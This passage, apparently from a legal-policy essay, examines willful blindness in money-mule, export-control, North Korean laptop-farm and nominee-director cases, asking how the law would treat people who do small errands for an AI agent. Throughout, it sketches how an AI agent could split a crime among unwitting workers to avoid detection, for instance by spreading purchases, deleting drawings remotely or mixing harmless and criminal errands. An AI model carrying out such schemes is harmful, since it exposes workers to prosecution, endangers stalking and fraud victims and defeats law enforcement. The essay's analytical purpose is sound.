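- At least sixteen transfers, worth $827,000 in total, reached Logitech from Schirmer's American account in nine months. They made up 83% of the money that the account received, although the company's customers were supposed to be in Africa.
- Sepetu told investigators that she owned the business, but she couldn't tell them its sales or profits. She produced three invoices, none of which named Logitech.
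- The account paid nearly $32,000 in personal expenses, including spa and salon visits.
- In February 2019 investigators asked her whether anything illegal was going on at Logitech. She said no, and the company then accepted five more transfers from Schirmer worth over $190,000.

Sepetu said she had trusted her long-term partner and had tried to find out about the business. The First Circuit noted that she could point to only two text messages, one about filing taxes and one about the company's yearly income. She did not ask in either message where the money came from.

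The trial judge's instruction required awareness of a high probability and conscious, deliberate avoidance of the truth. It excluded "mere negligence or mistake" and required a "deliberate effort to remain ignorant". The First Circuit nevertheless held that the defendants' refusal to investigate red flags was enough, and that prosecutors did not have to show that the defendants had cut short conversations or refused information.

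That is hard to reconcile with the judge's own words, or with the "active efforts" that the Supreme Court required in *Global-Tech*, a case the opinion does not mention. The ruling probably made little difference to Sepetu, because someone who accepts another $190,000 after the police have asked about the account has done more than stay silent. It could matter a great deal to a worker who noticed one odd detail in a listing, did the job that afternoon and never heard from the client again.

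The decision also does not establish that Sepetu was lying, because an appeals court must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask only whether a reasonable jury could have convicted. Trust in a partner is a believable explanation for the first few transfers, but a much weaker one for those after the police inquiry. She received 12 months and a day, well below the range of 63 to 78 months that the judge had calculated under the sentencing guidelines. Both sides had asked for a sentence below that range.

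### Shopping with stolen gift cards

In the gift-card case, the work was even more like an errand. Telephone scammers persuaded people to buy Target gift cards and read out the numbers. Blade Bai, Bowen Hu and Tairan Shi obtained more than 5,000 of these cards from an anonymous group in China called "Magic Lamp", according to the Justice Department's *Los Angeles County Trio Found Guilty of Laundering Target Gift Cards*. They sent the numbers to "runners", who used them to buy electronics and other gift cards in Target stores. Prosecutors put the total at more than $2.5 million over about 17 months.

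A jury convicted all three of conspiracy to launder money, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States v. Shi* (July 2026). The evidence of knowledge was strong. Someone had urged the defendants and their runners to use the cards quickly, before Target could freeze them. The defendants also knew that police were investigating particular transactions. They helped hide where the money had come from by reselling the goods through Bai's shop and sending part of the proceeds back to Magic Lamp.

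The trial judge had given a deliberate-ignorance instruction. The Ninth Circuit said the instruction, read as a whole, applied only to whether the defendants knew the agreement's purpose. The court also found abundant evidence that they had consciously avoided learning about the fraud. The decision is not a precedent, and the court dealt with the sentences in a separate opinion. The trial judge had sentenced Bai to 15 years, Hu to 10 and Shi to eight, according to the Justice Department's *Three Los Angeles County Men Sentenced to Federal Prison*.

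The runner Yan Fu is more relevant to task fragmentation than these three, who organised the work. Fu pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what Fu knew, and received a 20-month sentence. According to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, Fu visited as many as 17 Target shops in one day. Buying a tablet with a gift card is unremarkable, but buying tablets in 17 shops in a day looks like an attempt to avoid attention. An AI agent could instead hire 17 people to visit one shop each. Each might still wonder why a stranger could not use his own gift card, but none would see the pattern of purchases.

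### Warning letters

American agencies send most apparent mules a letter instead of charging them. In the 2024 campaign they served about 2,970 letters and charged more than 20 people. In 2023 they served more than 4,000 letters, filed 12 civil or administrative actions and charged more than 25 people, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Disrupts Networks Used to Transfer Fraud Proceeds*. Over the two years, that is roughly 150 letters for each person charged.

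More recent prosecution figures are not comparable. The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that its prosecutors had acted in over 400 cases against over 800 defendants since March. These figures cover scams in general, and they count extraditions, verdicts and sentences as well as new charges.

The letters warn people that they are helping fraudsters and explain what could happen if they continue. A mule who makes further transfers after receiving one can hardly claim ignorance. In 2023, prosecutors in California and Nebraska charged people who had ignored warnings, including one who had opened 11 accounts at seven financial institutions. A person who shows the letter to an online boyfriend and honestly believes his explanation might still lack knowledge, at least under the Model Penal Code's definition, but a jury could be hard to convince.

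A warning letter is much weaker evidence of what its recipient knew before receiving it. It suits people whose knowledge is uncertain because it stops an innocent mule without a prosecution and makes a dishonest one easier to convict next time. It also treats gullible people more fairly than Singapore's offence of failing to make checks, because it warns them specifically before they risk prison.

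Officials sometimes describe the law as harsher than it is. In a 2021 statement reprinted by The Examiner, the FBI's Brian Turner warned that acting as a mule is punishable "even if you don't know you're committing a crime". He is right if he means that ignorance of the law is no excuse, but a person is guilty under § 1956 only if they knew the money came from crime or were willfully blind to that fact.

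### How many mules know

Europol, the EU's police agency, runs a similar campaign called the European Money Mule Action with banks and police forces in Europe and beyond. The table combines totals the European Banking Federation published in 2021, in 2022, and in *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Arrests per 100 mules identified |
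|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 10 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 28 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 9 |

Police also opened 4,659 investigations in the 2023 operation, according to AEB's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023), a notice from a Spanish banking association. The arrest rate nearly tripled in 2022 and then fell back to about 10%. The share of mules who were guilty is unlikely to have changed that much for a single year, so the change probably has more to do with how the police worked. The arrests may also include recruiters, and not everyone arrested was necessarily convicted, although the federation's title mentions "jail time".

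None of these totals measures what the mules knew. In 2023 the Justice Department said only that some knew they were helping fraudsters and that others may not have. The small share of American mules who face charges doesn't show how many knew either, since prosecutors may send a letter instead of charging someone because they believe the person is innocent, can't prove guilt or consider the sums too small to justify a trial.

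Asking mules whether they knew would not settle the question, because people under investigation have a strong reason to claim ignorance, as the police in Singapore found. A survey of convicted mules would have the opposite problem, since it would leave out those whom prosecutors believed. What mules do after a warning letter may be more informative, but only if they carry on, which probably means they knew or did not care. Those who stop may have been innocent or just frightened.

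### Parcel receivers in Japan

Japanese prosecutors have had to prove something more specific than § 1956 requires. Japan's telephone-fraud groups divide their work among callers, *ukeko* (receivers), who collect money from victims or from the post, and people who withdraw money from cash machines. The police often catch only the receivers, who follow a contact's instructions and may not know the whole scheme (Konan University's law journal, 2022). Prosecutors charge receivers with fraud, so they must prove that a receiver who never spoke to the victim intended to take part in a fraud.

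In two judgments in December 2018 and one in September 2019, the country's Supreme Court considered receivers who had collected parcels of cash. In each case, a High Court had found no intent to defraud. All three times, the Supreme Court ruled that this finding was a serious factual error and restored the trial court's sentence.

In a case the Supreme Court of Japan decided on 11 December 2018, a caller told an 83-year-old that money was needed to sort out a problem over a place in a retirement home. The 83-year-old sent 1.5 million yen to a block of flats near Tokyo. The defendant went to a flat in the block, pretended to be the addressee and took the parcel from the delivery worker. Three days later, the court ruled on another defendant, who had received 300,000 yen at home in a parcel addressed to somebody else. That defendant had appealed only against the length of the sentence, but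 the High Court had raised the question of the fraud itself.

The Supreme Court of Japan's 2019 judgment involved the most elaborate errand. A 71-year-old had sent 3.5 million yen in two parcels to a vacant flat in Tokyo. The defendant pulled the missed-delivery slips out through the slot of the flat's letterbox and used the codes on them to open the building's parcel lockers (Okamoto, 2023). A collector then took the parcels. The sentences in the three cases ranged from two and a half years to four years and eight months, but all three defendants had also committed drug offences, so the sentences were not for collecting parcels alone.

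The legal scholar Ōba writes that receivers' intent was long difficult to prove because fraud groups often tell them very little. In Ōba's account, the 2018 rulings gave courts a way to infer intent from facts the receiver noticed. Ōba distinguishes facts that suggest some crime from facts that suggest fraud in particular. Someone who collects parcels under false names has reason to suspect a crime, but they might think the parcels contain drugs. That mistake could be a defence to a charge of fraud, though it would not help a mule charged under § 1956.

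The receivers' methods counted heavily against them, because honest people do not usually pose as a parcel's addressee or take delivery slips from an empty flat's letterbox. An AI agent could remove this warning sign by having parcels sent to workers in their own names and at their own addresses, and telling them that the company has no local office. Each worker would then be receiving one ordinary parcel, much as neighbours do for one another.

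### What applies to errands from an AI agent

Mule cases show that prosecutors can prove knowledge without a confession or testimony from someone who had told the defendant everything. Dividing the crime between scammers and launderers did not protect Sepetu or Olla, because the law did not require proof that they knew about the romance scams. A legislature that wanted to hold errand workers liable could likewise require proof only that they knew some felony was planned. It would still have to choose carefully which errands to cover.

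A request to move a stranger's money is suspicious in itself. A genuine company has its own bank account and needs an unusual reason to use somebody else's, so a mule who hears no good reason has grounds for suspicion before the first transfer. Street photographs have dozens of innocent uses, and most people who ask for them have one in mind. A jury that convicts a mule for asking no questions relies on a widely understood fact about banking, but it would have no similar reason to expect questions from a photographer.

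The fact the contributor doesn't know is also different. When money arrives in a mule's account, the fraud or drug sale has usually already happened, so there is a crime to find out about. The stalker's crime is still in the future, and the agent may not have planned it yet.

Much of the evidence against mules came from repetition. Sepetu received 16 transfers, Wert-Ruiz's business produced thousands of receipts and Fu visited up to 17 shops in a day. Mules also tend to keep money they can't explain, as Sepetu did when the company paid for her salon visits. A worker who takes one photograph for $10 leaves no pattern and makes no suspicious profit. A worker who watches a building for five mornings is easier to convict, but a planner could avoid that by hiring a different person each morning.

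Warning letters would have the same limitation. If police discovered the stalking plan after the second morning, they could ask the platform to warn everyone who had worked for that client, and anyone who worked for the client again on the third morning would find it hard to plead ignorance. The person who photographed the address would already have finished. A warning would stop them from helping again, but it could not show that they had known anything about the plan when they took the photograph.

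AI agents could also take over work done by people whom prosecutors now charge. In one case from the 2024 campaign, prosecutors in Missouri accused a man of recruiting college students as couriers to collect money from victims, and two others of giving the couriers their assignments, instructions and payment. An agent on a hiring platform could do all of this. The students' position would be much the same, but prosecutors would lose three defendants who could have testified about what they had told the students.

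Section 1956 would not necessarily apply just because a worker handled money, either. Suppose the stalker's agent asked one worker to pass fees to the other two. If the fees came from the stalker's wages, they would not be the proceeds of any crime, so the worker would not be guilty of concealing criminal money, even if the worker was certain the money was stolen.

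## What front-company and split-procurement cases show

Most money mules have little business experience, but manufacturers and exporters employ engineers, sales staff and lawyers. A court can therefore reasonably expect these companies to ask what an order is for. Some have still made parts for weapons programmes while believing, or claiming to believe, that the parts had an ordinary use. The buyers hid the real use by splitting orders among suppliers and using front companies, whose stated business conceals who is buying, paying or in control.

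### Iraq's supergun

In the late 1980s the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull was designing guns for Saddam Hussein's government under the name Project Babylon. The largest was to have a barrel about 150 metres long. Bull's company divided the work among European firms, none of which had to build anything that looked like a gun. Two British steel companies, Sheffield Forgemasters and Walter Somers, made tubes that the buyer described as pipes for a petrochemical plant.

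Walter Somers had doubts about the order and took them to a Member of Parliament, Sir Hal Miller, in 1988. Miller later told the House of Commons that he had passed the doubts on to the government and that the company had offered to withdraw from the contract. The Department of Trade and Industry told the firms that they did not need export licences, and they carried on. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, most of the tubes had left Britain by 10 April 1990, when customs officers at Teesport detained the last eight.

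Customs charged Peter Mitchell, managing director of Walter Somers, and Christopher Cowley, a metallurgist who had worked on the project for Bull. It withdrew the charges on 15 November 1990, which ended its investigation of both steel companies, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1992). Customs' lawyers had advised that the evidence was insufficient.

The more serious British export offence requires prosecutors to prove that a person was knowingly involved and meant to evade the controls. That would have been hard to prove against Mitchell, whose company had reported its suspicions to the authorities and offered to give up the work. Cowley had worked for the buyer, so that argument would have helped him less. But any trial would probably have come to focus on what officials had known. In 1992 a trial over machine tools for Iraq collapsed for much the same reason, after a former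 minister, Alan Clark, admitted that the government had known the tools might be used to make weapons.

Britain also had a lesser offence of exporting goods without the required licence, which required no proof of fraudulent intent. Customs charged Contractors 600 with this offence over castings sent to Iraq, then agreed to stay the case, according to another answer in Hansard (1992). A low fault requirement makes a conviction easier to obtain, but it still depends on the authorities' willingness to pursue the case.

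Walter Somers asked questions, as supporters of a duty of inquiry want workers to do, and asking probably protected its managing director. But asking did not stop the tubes, because the department that answered did not act on the warning.

### The Malaysian factory in the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, used a loose network of middlemen to supply other countries with equipment for enriching uranium. One middleman, B. S. A. Tahir, arranged for a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, to make parts for Libya. The factory had about 30 permanent staff and belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of an oil-services group.

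The fullest official account is the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). Tahir offered SCOPE what seemed to be a legitimate order for oil and gas parts, worth about 13 million ringgit (then about $3.4 million). The factory hired Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, as a consultant in April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. Tinner took back his drawings whenever the staff finished a component. He reportedly said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. The staff also said he erased the drawings stored on the factory's computer.

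The factory made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003, the Italian authorities searched a ship at Taranto and seized five containers bound for Libya. The parts were in wooden boxes marked with SCOPE's logo, which suggests that whoever packed them thought they had nothing to hide. Tinner left the factory the same month, apparently taking a hard disk and his own personnel file.

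The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what the parts were for and had broken no Malaysian law. Their best evidence came from specialists at two Malaysian nuclear agencies, who looked at photographs of the seized parts and found it difficult to confirm that they came from a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. The specialists said nobody could be sure what the parts were for without seeing much more of the assembly. A machinist who had been told the parts were for the oil industry had far less chance of recognising a nuclear purpose than these specialists, who knew that investigators suspected one.

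The police account calls for caution, partly because Scomi's biggest shareholder was the prime minister's son, and the prime minister called the parts "generic" while the investigation was still going on, as Dawn reported. The police also mentioned an early consignment that was addressed to one Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, in the factory's paperwork but went to another on Tinner's instructions. They did not discuss whether this should have worried anyone. According to Energy News Bulletin, Scomi's spokesperson said SCOPE had made the parts "in good faith" and sold them to Gulf Technical Industries, but the police found that all four main shipments had gone to a third company, Aryash Trading. An exporter that could not be sure which of three firms was its customer had a reason to ask more questions, even if the parts looked generic.

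Malaysia prosecuted nobody at the factory. It held Tahir without trial from May 2004 until June 2008, when an official said there was "no necessity to hold him" without saying whether investigators thought he was innocent, according to the Taipei Times (2008). Tahir later claimed that two of Scomi's heads had known where the parts were going, and sued them in 2009, according to a Wikipedia article reproduced on doc.surf, though he had an interest in sharing the blame.

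Other countries punished some of the people around the factory. A Swiss court convicted Urs Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012, but they had already spent enough time in custody to avoid returning to prison. In 2006, Japanese police arrested executives of Mitutoyo, a maker of measuring instruments, over equipment it had sold to SCOPE. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

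Splitting the work therefore protected the makers of the parts more than the middlemen. The network still needed Tinner inside the factory, where 30 people could later describe what he did. An AI agent could send drawings to a workshop and delete them remotely, leaving investigators with no consultant to arrest.

### What exporters have to ask

After the Khan network came to light, the UN Security Council required every country to adopt export controls on goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Malaysia passed a general export-control law in 2010. The United States already had rules that directly addressed sellers who preferred not to know how their goods would be used.

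The American export regulations define "knowledge" of a circumstance, in 15 C.F.R. § 772.1, to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls. Officials may infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, says the high-probability standard in these rules dates to 1996 and that American law on foreign bribery uses the same idea.

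Because this definition includes the words "future occurrence", an exporter can have knowledge of a use that nobody has yet begun. The Model Penal Code's rule covers only existing facts. If a legislature copied this definition into an offence of helping a stalker, the offence would cover an errand worker who thought it highly probable that the client would decide to stalk the target next week.

In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to its definition of knowledge and replacing "high probability" with a lower threshold, but it never adopted the change. An exporter who carelessly misses an obvious sign therefore still lacks knowledge, unless officials can show that the exporter was aware of the risk.

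The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* tells exporters what to do in practice. They must first look for anything abnormal in the order. The guidance lists 29 examples, including the following:

- The customer is reluctant to say what the product is for.
- The product does not suit the customer's business, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers.
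- The customer turns down routine installation or training.
- The final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that only arranges transport.

Under the guidance, an exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it unless there are red flags. If there are, the exporter must ask about the product's use, user and destination, then reconsider the order in light of the answers. If concerns remain, the exporter should refuse the order, or apply for a licence and wait. Companies should also not "self-blind", for example by having sales staff discourage customers from mentioning what they want a product for.

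The guidance states that it does not change the regulations, so failing to ask is mainly evidence of knowledge. This makes the duty milder than Singapore's offence of moving money without reasonable checks. The guidance is also more useful to an honest exporter than a general instruction to be careful, because it describes when to start asking and what to do if the answers are unsatisfactory.

American export law also varies the penalty with the degree of fault. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties for shipping controlled goods without a licence require no fault, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). But many ordinary goods need a licence only if the exporter knows of a prohibited use, so the definition of knowledge matters in civil cases too. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’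 Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* describes a $5.8 million settlement by TE Connectivity, which had sold low-level components to Chinese buyers linked to military programmes. The settlement relied on the high-probability standard and covered items that were not on the control list.

A prosecution that began in November 2025 shows how conspicuous a front company can be. A federal grand jury in Florida charged four men with conspiring to send restricted Nvidia AI chips to China, some of them through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the indictment, they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never taken part in a property deal. Prosecutors alleged that about 400 chips reached China before investigators disrupted later shipments. As with the bakery buying lasers, the purchase didn't fit the buyer's business, and an honest supplier who knew the customer's name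 would find it hard to explain why they had asked no questions.

The export rules work partly because a seller can compare an order's customer, product and destination. In the stalking example, each worker sees a task and a place but has no customer's line of business to compare them with.

### Hosting laptops for North Korean workers

North Korea places thousands of technology workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities. An employer in the United States posts a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's home. The scheme therefore needs a US resident to receive the laptop, switch it on and install software that lets the worker control it from abroad, each of which is an ordinary household task.

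Christina Chapman hosted a laptop farm for North Korean hackers at her home near Phoenix, Arizona, for three years. According to The Guardian, she had moved between low-paid jobs and unstable housing and was caring for her mother, who had cancer, when somebody contacted her on LinkedIn in 2020. *North Korean hackers ran US-based “laptop farm” from Arizona woman’s home* (Anderson, 2025) reports that she told the judge in a letter that she had wanted a job with weekday hours.

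Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. But she knew a great deal about the fraud, according to court records described in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025). Agents who searched her home in 2023 found 90 laptops, which she had labelled with the employer's name and the matching stolen identity. She had helped the workers verify those identities, received their pay and sent 35 packages to a Chinese city near the North Korean border. When she learned of the search, she deleted about ten Skype conversations.

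She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money, according to the US Department of Justice's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. Prosecutors did not need to prove she knew the workers were North Korean for any of these charges. For the fraud charge, it was enough that she knew they were deceiving employers about who and where they were. The US Supreme Court held in 2009 that aggravated identity theft requires a defendant to know that the identity belongs to a real person. A charge of willfully breaking sanctions on North Korea would have been much harder to prove if a jury believed what she told the FBI.

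Other hosts admitted less. Three men who pleaded guilty in Georgia in November 2025 had lent their identities to workers they knew were outside the United States, and kept the employers' laptops at home. Two of them also took drug tests for the workers. One, a serving soldier, earned about $51,000, and the other two less than $5,000 each. Erick Prince, who pleaded guilty in Florida that month, had supplied workers to American companies through his own firm, knowing the workers were abroad and using false identities. All four admitted conspiring to commit wire fraud, and the Justice Department's account of their pleas did not depend on their knowing which country the workers served.

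As with the worker who lies to a bank to get a car for a stalker, ignorance of the larger plan was no defence to the smaller wrong. Such ignorance may not do much to reduce the sentence either. Chapman received 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). That was almost exactly the middle of the 94 to 111 months that both sides had agreed to recommend. Prosecutors had argued for a long sentence partly to deter people from helping North Korea. The judge also ordered her to forfeit $284,000 due to the workers and to pay $176,850, the amount she charged in fees (Fortune, 2025).

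Chapman's long sentence did not depend only on what she said she did not know, because it also reflected three years of fraud with many victims. If an AI agent had instead sent each of her 90 laptops to a different household, with a message asking somebody to keep it switched on for a week while a colleague was travelling, no host would have seen 90 labels or handled anybody's wages. Some would have wondered why the employer could not keep the laptop in its own office, but prosecutors would have had far less evidence that any one of them understood the deception.

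### Directors in name only

Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there. Foreigners who want a Singapore company can pay a resident, called a nominee director, to fill the post. Many nominees do legitimate work, but criminals also use them to open companies and bank accounts to launder money. Singapore's Companies Act requires directors to use reasonable diligence, and breaching that duty is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison or a fine of up to S$5,000.

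Courts at first treated this as a minor matter. The Singapore Police Force (2020) reported that Beh Chuen Leng received the maximum fine in 2020 after he set up a company for a foreigner and gave up all control of it, including its bank account.

The Singapore High Court considered a more serious case in *Abdul Ghani bin Tahir v Public Prosecutor* (2017). Abdul Ghani, a chartered accountant, agreed to be a director of a vehicle-parts company without having met or spoken to its owner, and sent the owner the cheque book and internet banking device. Fraud victims then paid about US$322,000 into the account in six deposits. The bank sent him seven notices asking for money back. He emailed scans of them to the agent who had introduced the client, but she did not reply. By then he also knew that police were investigating another company the agent had asked him to set up.

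He was convicted of failing in his duties as a director and of neglect that had allowed the company to launder money. The Singapore High Court (2017) held that a director is guilty of neglect if they took no action when they knew, or should have known, of facts that called for action within their role. He had agreed to serve only to satisfy the residence rule, but the court held that a director cannot give up all supervision by contract. It required stronger evidence against a director who was further removed from the company's business. It upheld the convictions but cut his prison term from almost 27 months to 12, with a S$50,000 fine.

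*Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* involves a situation closer to that of an errand worker. Zheng, another accountant, was registered as a director of 384 companies. When he could no longer manage the work alone, he recruited Er Beng Hwa, who was unemployed, and paid him S$50 a year for each company. When Er asked what a local director had to do, Zheng told him he only had to sign the papers for registering companies and opening accounts. Er asked nothing further because he wanted the money, and he eventually became a director of 186 companies. More than US$2 million from frauds on three foreign businesses passed through the accounts of one of these companies.

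Er was fined S$4,000. Zheng was originally fined S$8,500 for his own failure and for helping Er to fail, but in *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025) the Singapore High Court replaced the fines with ten months in prison. The judges found that he had taken on directorships fully intending to neglect them, although he knew that criminals might misuse the companies. They considered his exploitation of Er's ignorance a significant aggravating factor. They also refused to let the size of the frauds dominate the sentence, since a nominee usually has no control over how much criminals steal.

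That result puts most of the blame on the person who recruited an ignorant helper and told him to remain ignorant. If an AI agent had recruited Er with the same assurances, Er would still have been fined, but there might have been no human recruiter to imprison.

Gladys Lim, who found her work through a Telegram job advertisement, did doubt that the companies she directed were legitimate. An unknown person paid her S$2,000 to be the director of all three, and she handed over her Singpass login. She did not supervise the companies, and C$400,000 from a fraudulent transfer arrived in one of their accounts. In February 2026 a court sentenced her to 21 months in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Woman Sentenced To 21 Months Imprisonment For Money Laundering Offences* (2026). She was convicted of failing in her duties as a director and of a laundering offence that requires at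 least reasonable grounds to believe that the money is criminal. She was paid far less than Zheng's business earned, but her suspicions exposed her to a much heavier penalty than the Companies Act allows.

### Whether an errand can carry a duty to ask

Each time Er and Lim signed a company's registration papers, they legally began a job that lasted as long as they were directors. Signing took only about ten minutes, so they could easily have thought of their work as a series of errands. But they had a right to see the company's records, months to look at them, and the power to resign. A person who photographs a building has none of these, and has nothing left to supervise after sending the picture.

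SCOPE could have spent several days investigating a $3.4 million order without losing much of its profit, but half an hour of checking could make a $10 errand not worth taking.

The American export guidance offers a better model because the duty to inquire begins only when there is a red flag, such as an instruction to stay out of sight. Its rule against self-blinding would also be easy to follow. It would bar a worker from agreeing in advance to ask no questions, or from telling the agent not to disclose a task's purpose.

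But an exporter with unresolved doubts can apply for a licence and let officials decide, while a worker can only turn the job down. Workers would need somewhere to report a suspicious listing, such as the platform or the police, and a legal defence if they report it before doing the work, like the one in British money-laundering law. Walter Somers's experience suggests that the report must also reach somebody able to compare it with other orders and willing to act.

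A stricter duty to check could be fair for people who run errands as a business. Someone who accepts 50 watching jobs a month from the same client has time to notice a pattern and earns enough to justify checking. This duty would not help when a plan gives one small task to each of 50 strangers.

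## Whether deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and whether juries can recognise it

Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge because they assume that a person who avoids learning the truth is as much to blame as one who knows it, an assumption legal philosophers call the equal-culpability thesis. Courts also assume that jurors can tell deliberate ignorance from a simple failure to think. If the thesis is wrong, courts punish some workers too severely. Even if it is right, jurors who can't recognise deliberate ignorance will convict some workers who simply failed to think.

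### Two reasons for not asking

Suppose two people each take a job watching a building for five mornings. Both think it highly probable that the client is a stalker, and neither asks. The calculating worker tells a friend, "If I don't know, they can't charge me." The reluctant worker needs the fee, and dozens of other people have applied. The client has written that this is a painful family matter and asked workers to respect the family's privacy.

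*Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (Husak and Callender, 1994) defines a willfully ignorant person as someone who has good reason to suspect the truth, does not use a quick, ordinary and reliable way to find out, and wants to stay ignorant in order to have a defence. Only the calculating worker meets this definition. The reluctant worker has a different motive and is at most reckless.

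Husak and Callender would not necessarily convict the calculating worker either if the statute requires knowledge, because only some willfully ignorant people have enough evidence to know the truth. They imagine two people who each find a gem and correctly believe it is a diamond. One cannot check. The other has a ruby, knows that only a diamond would scratch it, and decides not to try. Both have the same evidence, so refusing the test doesn't give the second person knowledge that the first lacks. Likewise, the calculating worker's silence adds nothing to what the worker knows about the client.

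Even if the calculating worker is as blameworthy as someone who knew, Husak and Callender think that convicting him under a statute that requires knowledge would violate the principle of legality, under which courts may punish only what the law already forbids. They compare this to attempted murder, where a gunman who misses by luck may be as wicked as one who hits, but no court would convict him of murder. They think legislatures that want to punish willful ignorance should say so in the statute.

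They also suspect that many willfully ignorant people are less culpable than people who know, because those who can stay ignorant usually play small parts, such as carrying a suitcase. They cite a proposal to punish participants in a crime half or two-thirds as severely as its organisers. That proposal would suit people who run errands for an AI agent. But the argument from small parts is a weak objection to the equal-culpability thesis, because a courier who knows everything plays just as small a part as one who avoids finding out.

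Luban (1999) observes in *Contrived Ignorance* that criminal defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they committed the crime. They ask what evidence the police have, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess, so that they can later deny having known. Luban distinguishes foxes, who intend to go ahead anyway and want an excuse ready, from ostriches, who are hiding from a moral choice. The calculating worker is a fox, and so a good candidate for being treated like someone who knew, while the reluctant worker is closer to an ostrich.

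The legal scholar Deborah Hellman asks whether the decision to stay ignorant was justified. A lawyer may have a professional duty not to investigate doubts about a client's planned testimony, and a doctor may have a similar duty not to investigate whether a patient is reselling medicine. The calculating worker has no such justification. The reluctant worker's appeal to privacy is better but still weak, because nobody tests what the worker's client says, whereas a prosecutor will test the story of a lawyer's client. Fear of losing a small fee is hardly a justification when somebody may be in danger. A courier has a much better justification for leaving a patient's sealed prescription unopened.

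In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Sarch asks what principle could allow courts to "pretend that actually ignorant defendants possessed the knowledge required by statute". An earlier article by Sarch, *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, rejects the broad thesis that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, along with the narrower versions offered by Husak, Luban and Hellman. It relies instead on a duty to investigate reasonably before acting. Under that duty, it matters how much a person stands to lose by investigating. Sarch's examples include a landlord who suspects a tenant of making drugs but would be in danger if he looked into it, and a parent who doesn't ask about an adult child's suspicious package because the two have only recently reconciled. The reluctant worker has less to lose than either and could turn the job down, so Sarch would probably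 find a breach of the duty.

Simons accepts in principle that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge when the person's reason for staying ignorant is bad enough, partly because such a person would most likely have gone ahead even with full knowledge. That is probably true of the calculating worker, who has already prepared for an arrest. The reluctant worker might have quit on learning the truth, or might have needed the money too much to quit.

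The thesis is therefore convincing for the calculating worker but doubtful for the reluctant one, yet *Heredia* lets courts in the Ninth Circuit treat both as if they knew. The reluctant worker still exposed a stranger to serious danger for a fee, but a recklessness offence with a lower maximum sentence would fit that conduct better.

### How likely the crime must seem

Husak and Callender also object to requiring that the person be aware of a high probability. In their example, a stranger offers two tourists $100 each to carry suitcases home and won't say what is inside. They refuse, suspecting something illegal, but accept after he tells them that one of the suitcases is empty, without saying which. Each now thinks there is about an even chance of carrying something illegal. With three tourists and two empty suitcases, the chance falls to one in three. Husak and Callender think all of them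 may still be willfully ignorant.

An AI agent could dilute suspicion in the same way by assigning two harmless errands and one criminal one, and telling all three workers that it had done so. No worker would have reason to think their own errand was probably criminal, so none would satisfy the test in *Global-Tech*. Husak and Callender are right that this would be an odd way to escape blame, since all three would know that one of them was helping with a crime. But a careful planner would not tell the workers about the mixture, and they would not be suspicious unless they were told.

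Simons thinks the drafters of the Model Penal Code meant "high probability" to be more than 50%. If so, the Code's exception for people who actually believe that the relevant fact does not exist makes little sense. A person can hardly think there is a 70% chance that a package contains drugs and also believe that it contains none.

### Why Simons would suspend the doctrine

Simons reviewed hundreds of recent willful-blindness cases and found that courts almost never tell jurors what "high probability" means, so one juror might set the threshold at 30% and another at 90%. Many judges also fail to explain that recklessness is not enough. In 2018, an appeals court approved an instruction that had jurors decide whether the defendant had acted with "deliberate disregard" of a fact, a phrase close to the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness.

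Appeals rarely correct these mistakes. Courts often find an error in the instruction but uphold the conviction, commonly because there was enough evidence of actual knowledge. Appeals therefore offer poor protection to a worker whose jury may have convicted on the faulty instruction.

Simons would have courts stop using the doctrine until research shows that jurors can apply a narrow version of it consistently. If precedent prevents that, he would require proof that the defendant stayed ignorant to avoid liability, or for some other highly culpable reason. He also points out that prosecutors often use the doctrine in drug cases, which fall disproportionately on Black and Latino defendants, although its supporters value it as a way to convict executives who arrange not to know. Someone doing $20 errands is in a position more like a drug courier's than an executive's.

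Simons accepts as legitimate the objection that, without the willful blindness doctrine, courts might quietly stretch the meaning of "knowledge". Experiments suggest that jurors already do this.

### Whether jurors can tell knowledge from suspicion

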